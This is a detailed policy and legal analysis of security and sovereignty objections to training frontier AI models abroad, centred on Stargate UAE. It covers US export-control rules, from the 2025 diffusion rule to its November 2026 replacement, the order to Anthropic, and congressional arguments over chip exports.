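# Security and sovereignty objections to training frontier AI models outside the United States

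## What is placed abroad when a frontier model is trained there

A frontier training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce one of the most capable AI models of its time. US companies carry out most of these runs, and so far they have built their biggest data centres at home. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the sites that have held the record for computing capacity since August 2024, and all of them are in the United States. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose announced capacity would be large enough for such a run. US legislators, national-security analysts and AI safety researchers have argued that the largest runs should stay in the United States. They worry about different threats, such as the copying of files, foreign court orders, missile strikes and untrustworthy business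 partners. How much each threat matters depends on what a run physically consists of and who has access to it.

### The size of a run

A language model is a very long list of numbers called model weights. Training starts with nearly random weights. The computers feed text through the model, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) share the work and constantly exchange results, which is the main reason developers pack them close together.

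GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). According to Epoch AI's figures, the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. But chips and methods improve so fast that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later.

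The best recent figure for chips is more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra as the company's first run on that many in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported a post in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips and promised 400,000 more GPUs "coming online next".

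Power can be worked out from that, roughly. OpenAI's main US site is in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that one building there holds about 50,000 such chips and supplies 103 megawatts to the computing equipment. Two buildings, then, for a run like Astra: 206 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, which brings the total to somewhere between 250 and 310 megawatts. (This stacks one estimate on another, so it gives the scale and no more.)

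Most training runs are much smaller than this. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss public model, describes a run that would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs and use some 5 gigawatt-hours for computing. A 206-megawatt cluster running at full power for the same 90 days would use about 445 gigawatt-hours. The dispute in the United States concerns the largest runs. Epoch AI found that their power demand has grown 2.2-fold a year and projects that a single run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Such a run might not fit on one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that developers could link many smaller data centres into one cluster, so a developer could in principle place part of a run abroad and keep the rest at home.

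Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. One chatbot response takes about 100 trillion calculations, roughly a trillionth of the training total, and many separate machines can do this work side by side. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings in 2026, points out that inference works better close to users, because distance adds delay, while training depends far less on location. Both inference and training abroad put a copy of the finished weights in a foreign building, but training also puts most of what it took to make them there.

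### What sits in the building

The hardware is the expensive part. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the whole Abilene site at $31.2 billion, for computing power equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts use this unit, the H100-equivalent, to compare sites with different chips. The Brookings researchers note that a smuggler could move an H100 or H200, but that the WSE-3, a chip from the US company Cerebras, is much harder to steal. The wrong user can also get access to a chip that stays in its rack, if somebody rents out time on it. Export officials call both cases diversion.

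The model's weights are also placed abroad. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, so that the run can resume after a fault. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and a checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as useful as the final version. Because copying a file leaves the original in place, the owner may never notice a theft.

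The site also holds the training data and the training code, along with the settings and methods that the developer has found by trial and error. A rival who got the weights would have one model, but the code and methods could also help it build a better one next. A site that also hosts research holds even more of this knowledge, since the final run is only the last step. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much computing power on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as they do on that run.

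The training run itself is also at risk. It occupies the chips for months, and anyone who can cut the power or cooling, or lock out the staff, can stop it. Checkpoints limit the lost work if the developer keeps copies elsewhere and has another cluster of similar size to move to, but spare clusters of that size are scarce. An intruder could also leave the run going and tamper with what the model learns, which might be worse.

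### Why build abroad, and why the UAE

The case for training abroad starts with electricity. In parts of the United States, a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. The Brookings researchers also cite slow permits, shortages of equipment and skilled labour, and local hostility. Some counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, and several state legislatures are considering wider ones. Other governments offer plentiful energy, quick permits and subsidies. The Gulf states also offer capital from their sovereign wealth funds, which matters to developers that depend on private investors. These advantages are real but easy to overstate. The same researchers say that the United States has one of the fastest times to power in the world, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that planned US power supply and links between regions are probably enough for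 training runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts. Gulf power is also limited. A five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi could need power equal to up to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

That campus is the main test case. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that its builder is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Reuters puts the cost of that phase at $30 billion.

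Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimated in November 2026 that the first 200 megawatts would be running by December, and the full gigawatt, about two million H100-equivalents, by early 2028. These dates are uncertain because the latest detailed satellite image behind them was a year old. The first 200 megawatts would have almost the same computing power as two Abilene buildings, or roughly what Astra needed. Official descriptions focus on inference. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus as a base for serving the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometres, but the hardware could also be used for training.

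### Who holds which role

Six parties can have some control over a training site. The developer designs the model and runs the training job. The chip owner buys the hardware and usually rents it out. An operator keeps the machines working, a landlord owns the land and buildings, and a power supplier provides the electricity. The host government, that of the country where the data centre stands, makes the law there and commands the police.

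One company can fill several of these roles, and the developer often fills only the first. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At Abilene, for example, where OpenAI trained its earlier model GPT-5.5, the infrastructure company Crusoe built the site and the cloud company Oracle owns the hardware, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI told Bloomberg that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the supercomputer, Data Center Dynamics reported. This report's account of the division of labour in Abu Dhabi comes from *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), published on the UAE president's official site, mohamedbinzayed.ae, and from Epoch AI's estimate of who will own the chips.

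| Role | Abilene, Texas | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Chip owner | Oracle | G42 (likely) |
| Operator | Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Builder of the site | Crusoe | G42 |
| Power | On-site gas and the grid | Nuclear, solar and gas, as planned for the campus |
| Host government | United States | UAE |

Renting somebody else's chips is normal, so it is no objection to Abu Dhabi in particular. Abu Dhabi stands out because the local company and the government are so closely linked. In Texas, private companies own the chips and the buildings, and the government is a separate party that they can take to court. In Abu Dhabi, the person who controls the builder and probable chip owner also runs national security for the host government. A dispute with either the company or the government would probably put OpenAI and Oracle in dispute with both. However,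 American companies would operate the cluster, which is a considerable advantage in daily practice.

### Why chips and weights count as exports

The US government regulates what is placed abroad mainly through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and requires exporters to get a licence first for some of them. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, covers everything of US origin anywhere in the world, along with certain foreign-made products that contain US parts or derive from US technology. An item within scope needs a licence only if another part of the rules requires one for that item, destination or user. Published software and information are outside the rules altogether.

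BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" broadly, to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Sending model weights abroad over a cable is therefore an export, just as shipping chips is. So is showing controlled source code to a foreign engineer inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* also covers conversations and access. If exporting a piece of controlled software would need authorisation, so does any act that releases it, such as sharing a password. Training a model abroad could involve several of these at once, including shipping chips, putting code on foreign servers and giving local staff access to it.

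The weights of a model trained in Abu Dhabi are created there rather than shipped from the United States, so a US regulator has to rely on export-control rules for foreign-made products or on conditions in the licence for the chips. The diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and later withdrew, restricted both chips and weights.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026); the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*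 (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented". A similar order could shut out the people working on a company's training run in another country.

### The risks, and the question they lead to

The August 2026 Brookings paper gives the clearest list of the risks. It is a scoping paper, the first of a series, so it does not estimate how likely they are. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google itself builds data centres.

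The first risk is theft and sabotage. Foreign intelligence services, insiders or other intruders might steal weights and trade secrets, damage equipment, or gain hidden access and manipulate the model. These risks also exist at sites in the United States. The researchers consider frontier sites abroad distinctive because so much value sits in a single facility, and because losing it could quickly put the United States at a strategic disadvantage.

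A data centre is subject to local law, and a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, without anyone having to break in. The researchers extend this worry to close allies, whose legal and intelligence systems do not always serve US interests.

Long-term dependency develops more slowly and is harder to see. Once a developer relies on a foreign site that cost tens of billions of dollars, moving out is expensive, and the host government gains leverage it can use in an unrelated dispute. The researchers compare this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though they think AI data centres are unlikely ever to become so concentrated. They add that the US government might end up committed to defending the sites.

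The fourth risk is physical attack, as happened in March 2026 when Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Even a host government that promises not to seize a building cannot guarantee that no one will attack it.

The researchers think the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. They do not conclude that frontier computing must stay in the United States. Their approach seems right, given the inventory above. A cluster that only answers chatbot requests exposes the finished weights, while one in the middle of a frontier run also exposes the checkpoints, the methods and months of unfinished work. The researchers also say the risks will vary according to whether a large US cloud company or a foreign one runs the site.

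The local partner needs to be vetted separately, since a sound contract with the wrong company protects very little. AI safety researchers also worry about who will control very powerful systems and whether anyone will still be able to supervise them. A licensing official or a developer's board would first have to determine whether US law allows the training run at all, then test each of these objections against the particular site.

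## The 2025 US rule on where frontier models may be trained, and its withdrawal

In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that covered, among other things, where companies could train frontier models. The government never enforced the rule and deleted it in November 2026, so a licensing official cannot use it to reject a proposal to train abroad. The rule still matters because it turned general worries about foreign training into percentages and conditions, and anyone drafting a new restriction would probably start from those.

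### Who could buy how many chips

BIS published the diffusion rule five days before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups. According to the White House, chip sales to 18 close allies and partners, including the United Kingdom and Japan, were unrestricted. China and other countries of concern faced the tightest controls. The rest of the world, including the UAE, could buy advanced chips only within limits. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article strongly opposed to the rule, counts more than 120 countries in this middle group.

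Within the middle group, the limits depended on the buyer. BIS could approve a company in advance as a validated end user, which let it receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. Companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally could apply for universal status, which covered many countries. Companies from most other places could apply for national status, which covered one country. Anyone without either status needed a licence for large orders and had to fit within a national cap.

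| | Universal status | National status | No status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company | United States or a listed ally | Anywhere except a country of concern | Anywhere except a country of concern |
| Limit on chips in the UAE | 7% of the company's total computing power | About 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years | A share of the national cap of about 50,000 advanced GPUs |
| Training a frontier model in the UAE | Only with BIS authorisation | Only with BIS authorisation | No specific clause, but BIS could set terms in the chip licence |

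A government could double its national cap from 50,000 to 100,000 advanced GPUs by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, so most universities and hospitals were unaffected. The caps were tight for frontier training. If an "advanced GPU" is roughly an H100, 50,000 of them would provide about a twentieth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene.

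### The percentages

BIS set out the conditions for validated end users in its *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, published as Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. Most of the 19 clauses cover ownership, record-keeping and security, including standards for protecting model weights. Clauses 6, 7 and 8 cover location.

Clause 6 allowed a company with universal status to install at most 25% of its computing power outside the United States and the listed allies, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. BIS measured computing power by adding up the "total processing performance" (TPP) of a company's advanced chips. TPP combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each calculation, so a new chip counts for more than an old one.

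A US cloud company with one million equally powerful chips would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in countries outside the list, including up to 70,000 in the UAE. To build a 500,000-chip campus in Abu Dhabi, it would need about 7.1 million chips in total (500,000 ÷ 0.07), with at least 3.6 million in the United States. Epoch AI expects the full Stargate UAE cluster to have the computing power of about two million H100s. A company would need nearly 29 million H100-equivalents to build it, or 29 sites the size of Abilene.

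Because the limit was a percentage, however, it would have allowed a company more chips in a country as its total grew. A company with 1.5 million chips of the kind OpenAI used for Astra could have put 105,000 of them in the UAE without breaching clause 6, roughly enough for another training run of Astra's size. The limit also applied to each company separately, so several cloud companies could each have placed 7% of their chips in the same country. Clause 6 alone would have delayed frontier-sized clusters in the Gulf by a few years, perhaps less.

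### The training clause and the storage clause

Clause 7 was much stricter. Without authorisation from BIS, a validated end user could not train a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside the United States and the listed allies. It also could not rent out computing power in any location for such training to a company headquartered outside those countries, so an Emirati company could not avoid the clause by renting chips in Texas.

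The controlled models were those under entry 4E091 of the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of items that may need an export licence. The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Ostrovsky estimates about that many for a recent frontier model, so the clause affected little besides frontier training runs. Developers were free to publish their weights.

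Because of the words "in part", a developer that linked several data centres into one cluster would have needed authorisation to do even a small share of a frontier run in Abu Dhabi. But clause 7 had an exception for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to adjust its behaviour or add skills. A company could have fine-tuned a controlled model anywhere the rules let it hold the weights, as long as this took no more than 25% of the operations of the original training. For a model right at the threshold, the limit would have been 2.5 × 10^25 operations. A developer could therefore have done the main run at home and much of the later work abroad.

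Inference was also exempt. BIS wrote that it would prohibit validated end users from offering inference abroad only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

Clause 8 limited where a validated end user could store controlled weights. It allowed storage in the United States and the listed allied countries. It also allowed storage in most other countries, provided that a company headquartered in the United States or a listed ally owned or operated the facility, and that the site met BIS's standards for cybersecurity and staff vetting. It barred storage in Macau and in the countries under a US arms embargo (known as Country Group D:5), which include China.

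G42 is the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. If it is, OpenAI's and Oracle's percentages would not have mattered, because clause 6 counted only the chips that a company or its corporate group owned. G42 would have needed national status, which depended on an agreement between the two governments and came with a ceiling of about 320,000 GPUs, less than a sixth of what the site is meant to hold. Clause 8 would probably have allowed OpenAI to keep finished weights there, since American companies are to operate the cluster. Clause 7, which applied to both national and universal status, would have barred a frontier training run there unless BIS agreed to it.

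Under the rule, a data center in Abu Dhabi could have served OpenAI's models but not trained them, which would have kept most of the checkpoints and training code out of the facility. The exception for fine-tuning would have weakened that protection somewhat, since fine-tuning also requires code and methods that a rival would want.

Clause 7 was ambiguous in at least one respect. It restricted what the validated end user did, but developers usually rent their chips. If a US developer without validated end user status had trained a model on another company's chips in Abu Dhabi, lawyers could have argued over whether the developer or the chips' owner was doing the training. BIS never had to resolve this question.

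Clause 7 did not bind companies without any status, but other parts of the rule required them to get a licence to export controlled weights to much of the world. Gayed notes that the rule also extended US jurisdiction to some weights made abroad, through a foreign direct product rule. Such a provision brings a foreign-made item under US law because it was made with US technology. Weights created in Abu Dhabi could therefore have come under US law.

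The rule also required cloud companies to treat some training jobs as a warning sign and check whether they could lawfully give the customer the resulting weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export. The main target was Chinese developers, who could not buy the chips but could rent time on them.

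### The aim and the objections

In January 2025, the White House wrote that "it is essential that we do not offshore this critical technology", and that universal status would let trusted companies expand quickly abroad "while keeping frontier training at home". Under the rule, companies with this status could ship large numbers of chips without seeking permission for each shipment if they kept most of their computing power, and all of their frontier training runs, in the United States or an allied country.

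Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reports that chip and AI executives complained the rule would hold back development, and that European Union officials feared losing access to chips they needed. The officials had reason to worry, since the rule's list of allies left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland. The firm's later briefing, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, reports that critics also argued that countries unable to get enough American chips would buy from competitors, who would use the sales to catch up.

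The Trump administration took up these objections when it came into office. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with other governments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

Most of this concerns the caps and the ranking of countries. It has less force against clause 7. A country in the middle group could have lived with the training clause and still bought chips, hosted inference and built an AI industry of its own. The argument about lost customers is also weaker here, because an American developer that may not train in Abu Dhabi will train in Texas, not switch to Chinese chips. (An Emirati developer might.)

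BIS could therefore have tried to drop the caps and keep the training clause, but the clause depended on the caps. It bound only companies that had applied for a status, and they would have applied mainly to escape the licences and quotas. Where chips needed no licence, no company would have had a reason to accept the clause. A standalone ban on frontier training abroad would need another mechanism, such as conditions in chip licences or a licence requirement for the weights.

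### An announcement without a repeal

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce them. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave the instruction, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* by the law firm Akin. The department promised a replacement and published three guidance documents in the meantime, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE later that month.

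Commerce published two versions of its press release. The web page said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF, dated a day earlier, said it had "initiated" one. Neither version repealed the diffusion rule, because a federal agency normally has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one, and Commerce had not done so. The rule therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

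In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. Her question concerned the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress can then vote the rule down. Commerce had not submitted the announcement, arguing that a press release is not a rule.

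*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, a GAO decision of 12 May 2026, treated the two parts of the announcement separately. The rescission was only planned, so Congress had nothing to review yet, and the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. But GAO concluded that the instruction not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before the instruction could take effect.

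GAO rejected Commerce's argument that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO had previously accepted agencies' decisions about which violations to pursue. In 2024, it found that the Department of Education did not need to submit a temporary pause in penalties for student borrowers who missed payments. But those borrowers still owed the money, and interest continued to build up. In GAO's view, Commerce had gone further by suspending the duties themselves, for everyone and with no end date. GAO also pointed to Commerce's own statement that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which an internal decision about staff priorities would not have had.

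GAO's reasoning seems sound, but its decision did not make BIS enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury still advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule. The government has five years to bring a case for an export violation, so a later administration could in theory pursue a company that had relied on the press release. Pillsbury thought such companies had an arguable defence. The board of a developer shipping chips to the Gulf therefore had a legal risk to weigh, though probably a small one.

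### What Congress did, and what BIS still enforced

The decision allowed Congress to pass a resolution of disapproval, which would cancel the instruction and bar Commerce from issuing another in "substantially the same form", as Pillsbury explained. BIS would then have had no standing policy against enforcing the diffusion rule, including clause 7.

Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. No resolution against the instruction appears to have followed. She had used the same procedure in March against another BIS decision, a one-year suspension of controls on affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. WTFVote's *A joint resolution providing for congressional disapproval* (2026) lists the March resolution as having reached the Senate calendar. Either resolution would have needed the president to sign a measure against his own Commerce Department, or two-thirds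 of both houses to override his veto, so neither was likely to become law.

Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company's data centre was somewhere else. The 2025 diffusion rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licence system, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies began to ask whether it had stopped enforcing the older requirement too. On 31 May 2026 BIS replied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied and also covered companies whose ultimate parent was in one of those places. The policy of non-enforcement covered only chips for everyone else.

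For frontier training in the Gulf, the guidance restricts who may receive the chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, for example, needs a licence. The guidance does not limit training by OpenAI or restore the withdrawn rule's percentages, training clause or storage clause.

### The order to Anthropic

Less than two weeks later the same department restricted two AI models directly, with an order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June. The order, signed by Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS does not have to consult the public first or publish the letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export of the models or any transfer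 between or within foreign countries.

The government did not release the letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick's reason for the controls was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

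Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had this power. Anthropic's foreign users typed requests and got replies, but never received the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it an unsettled question whether this counts as an export. BIS's earlier opinions suggest that it does not. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software on a US server, as long as foreign users could not download it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching export law to cover the mere use of a model.

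A licence requirement is easier to justify for training a model abroad than for letting someone in Paris use a chatbot. To train abroad, the developer would have to put the weights themselves on foreign machines, along with code it had probably written in the United States, and requiring a licence for that doesn't depend on a new theory of what counts as an export. A model trained entirely abroad is a harder legal case, because BIS would first have to show that US jurisdiction extends to the new weights.

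The government was not enforcing entry 4E091, the general control on weights with a published threshold, but it did control two named models for 18 days. For a developer, an "is informed" letter is in some ways more worrying than clause 7. Under clause 7, a company knew in advance which models and countries were covered and how to ask for permission, whereas a letter can arrive in the middle of a training run. The letter also covers transfers within a country, so it could stop a developer in Abu Dhabi from giving a local contractor access to a checkpoint.

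### The rule of November 2026

BIS had said it would replace the diffusion rule with a more streamlined framework for the secure use of American AI technology abroad. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reported that in February 2026 BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review. The rule that appeared in November had a different name and a narrower purpose. BIS's press release said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

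BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinds the diffusion rule, which BIS says it "has never" enforced. It deletes entry 4E091 on model weights, the provision for weights made abroad and the caps. Gayed also lists among the deletions the 2025 framework for validated data centres, which contained the location clauses. The US therefore no longer has a standing rule controlling where model weights go. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two parts of the old system remain in force, an exception for some chip manufacturing and worldwide US jurisdiction over advanced chips that other countries make with US technology.

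The new controls mostly concern Chinese use of foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer later, so an operator in Abu Dhabi could not install chips for an American tenant and then rent them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days. BIS exempted computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, which it considers less dangerous.

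BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Under the 2025 rule, a US cloud company with universal status could have put up to 7% of its computing power in Malaysia and would have needed BIS's permission to train a frontier model there. The new requirement does not limit how many chips such a company can ship there or what it can train on them.

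In its 2025 rule, BIS treated the location of a frontier training run as a risk in itself, whoever carried it out. Its 2026 rule instead depends on who uses the computers and where that company is headquartered. In principle, this addresses diversion, but it does little about risks tied to the site, such as a host government seeking leverage or a missile strike, because an American company using a foreign data centre faces those too.

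The UAE is in a different position from Malaysia. Before 2025 it belonged to another set of countries for which advanced chips needed a licence, and the November rule restores the licence requirements for that set. A separate US rule of July 2026 covers the UAE specifically. Where BIS requires a licence, it could attach a condition similar to clause 7, such as a ban on training models above 10^26 operations or a requirement to give notice before doing so. Such a condition would bind only the parties to that licence.

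BIS may still revise the rule and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Congress could also overturn it under the Congressional Review Act, but a resolution must reject the whole rule, so members who wanted the training clause back would have to give up the new restrictions on Chinese customers.

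## Weighing how much computing power can leave the United States

Since November 2026 no general US rule has barred an American company from training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, though the chips may still need a licence. A legislator can still object that a frontier data centre abroad is a loss to the United States, even if nobody ever steals from it or attacks it, because the chips, the jobs and the next round of construction have gone to another country.

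### The argument in Congress

Seven Democrats in Congress took up this argument on 16 May 2025, in response to deals for very large numbers of AI chips that President Trump had announced that week while touring the Gulf. They included their party's senior members on the Senate committees for intelligence, armed services and foreign relations. Warner, Coons and colleagues (2025), in *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI*, warned that if leading AI companies moved their frontier computing to the Middle East, the United States could come to depend on the region for AI as heavily as it does on Taiwan for advanced chips. They were open to exports, but wanted the chips to go to trusted companies, in reasonable numbers and with credible security.

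On 19 May eight Senate Democrats (2025), including Elizabeth Warren and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state. They were more concerned with American buyers, who were already waiting for chips and would probably have to wait longer. They also thought the deals would encourage companies to move data centres to "the highest bidder".

The argument became bipartisan on 31 July, when Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, joined Warren in writing to the same two secretaries about the planned replacement for the diffusion rule (Warren and Rounds, 2025). The two senators accepted that the old rule had been too complicated. But they called computing infrastructure for frontier training a "core American advantage" and wanted the new rule to encourage companies to keep most of it in the United States.

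The senators claimed that chips sold abroad reduce the supply for American buyers, that foreign subsidies will draw the industry away as they drew away chip factories, and that a lead in total computing power is a national asset in itself. All three claims depend on how many chips are going abroad.

### What half a million chips a year amounts to

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, cites press reports of a preliminary US–UAE agreement under which the UAE could receive up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips a year. American firms such as Microsoft and Oracle would install 400,000 of them at sites in the UAE, and G42 would get 100,000.

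On Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, each chip needs about 2.06 kilowatts for computing, or 2.5 to 3.1 kilowatts with cooling and other overheads.

| Recipient in the UAE | Chips a year | Power for computing | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | 400,000 | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW |
| G42 | 100,000 | 206 MW | 0.25–0.31 GW |
| Total | 500,000 | 1,030 MW | 1.2–1.5 GW |

At the same power per chip, the 35,000 chips that the US government has approved for one Gulf company would need roughly 100 megawatts. Shipments of 500,000 chips a year would fill the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in three to four years.

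Official announcements are harder to interpret, because they often pair the power of the finished site with the number of chips in an early delivery. Chavez puts the number of chips in the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster at about 100,000, but at Abilene's rate of power use per chip, they would use less than a third of the cluster's power. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, has announced 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt site, where they would use about a tenth of the power at the same rate.

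The UAE's entire yearly allotment of half a million chips would fill ten buildings like those at Abilene, but demand from the largest American developers is on the same scale. The allotment would be only a quarter larger than the batch of 400,000 GPUs that Nvidia's Jensen Huang promised after Astra.

Humain's plans allow a rough estimate of the Gulf's share of the world's AI computing power. According to Chavez, the company aims to process 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030, with 6.6 gigawatts of capacity. If workloads are proportional to power, the world total would be about 94 gigawatts, and Humain's sites and the full Abu Dhabi campus would together make up 12% of it. The Gulf may build much less, since Humain's target is an ambition rather than a forecast. A 12% share would be far too small to create the kind of dependence that the United States has on Taiwan.

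A single developer could still become dependent on computing power abroad. G42's 100,000 chips are the smaller part of the agreement, but OpenAI trained Astra on not many more. Exports that barely change the national total can therefore be enough to train a frontier model.

The majority test that Warren and Rounds proposed has the same weakness. A developer with a million training chips could keep 510,000 in the United States and put 490,000 in one cluster in Abu Dhabi. It would pass the test and could still do its largest training run there. The diffusion rule's training clause avoided this problem because it applied to each frontier run.

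### Do exported chips come from American buyers?

The Senate Democrats cited two pieces of evidence for a chip shortage: a backlog for Blackwell chips that stretched to the end of 2025, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company was "out of GPUs". Chip factories can't expand production within a few months, so over that period each chip sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for data centers in the United States.

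But most of the reported shipments would go to American firms. Microsoft can still use the chips it puts in the UAE, and OpenAI will use some of G42's. As the Senate Democrats themselves noted, the buyers most likely to lose out are American start-ups, which have no data centres in the Gulf and less influence with Nvidia than a large cloud company or a sovereign buyer.

The effect also depends on electricity, because exporting a chip hurts an American company only if the company could have powered it at home. A start-up that wants a few hundred GPUs can usually find the power for them, so it is limited by the supply of chips. A developer that wants a gigawatt may wait years for a grid connection, and more chips would not help it in the meantime. If planned US power supply is enough, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged likely, the wait for power will delay large developers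 more than it limits their eventual size. Exports therefore probably hurt the largest developers less than the senators feared.

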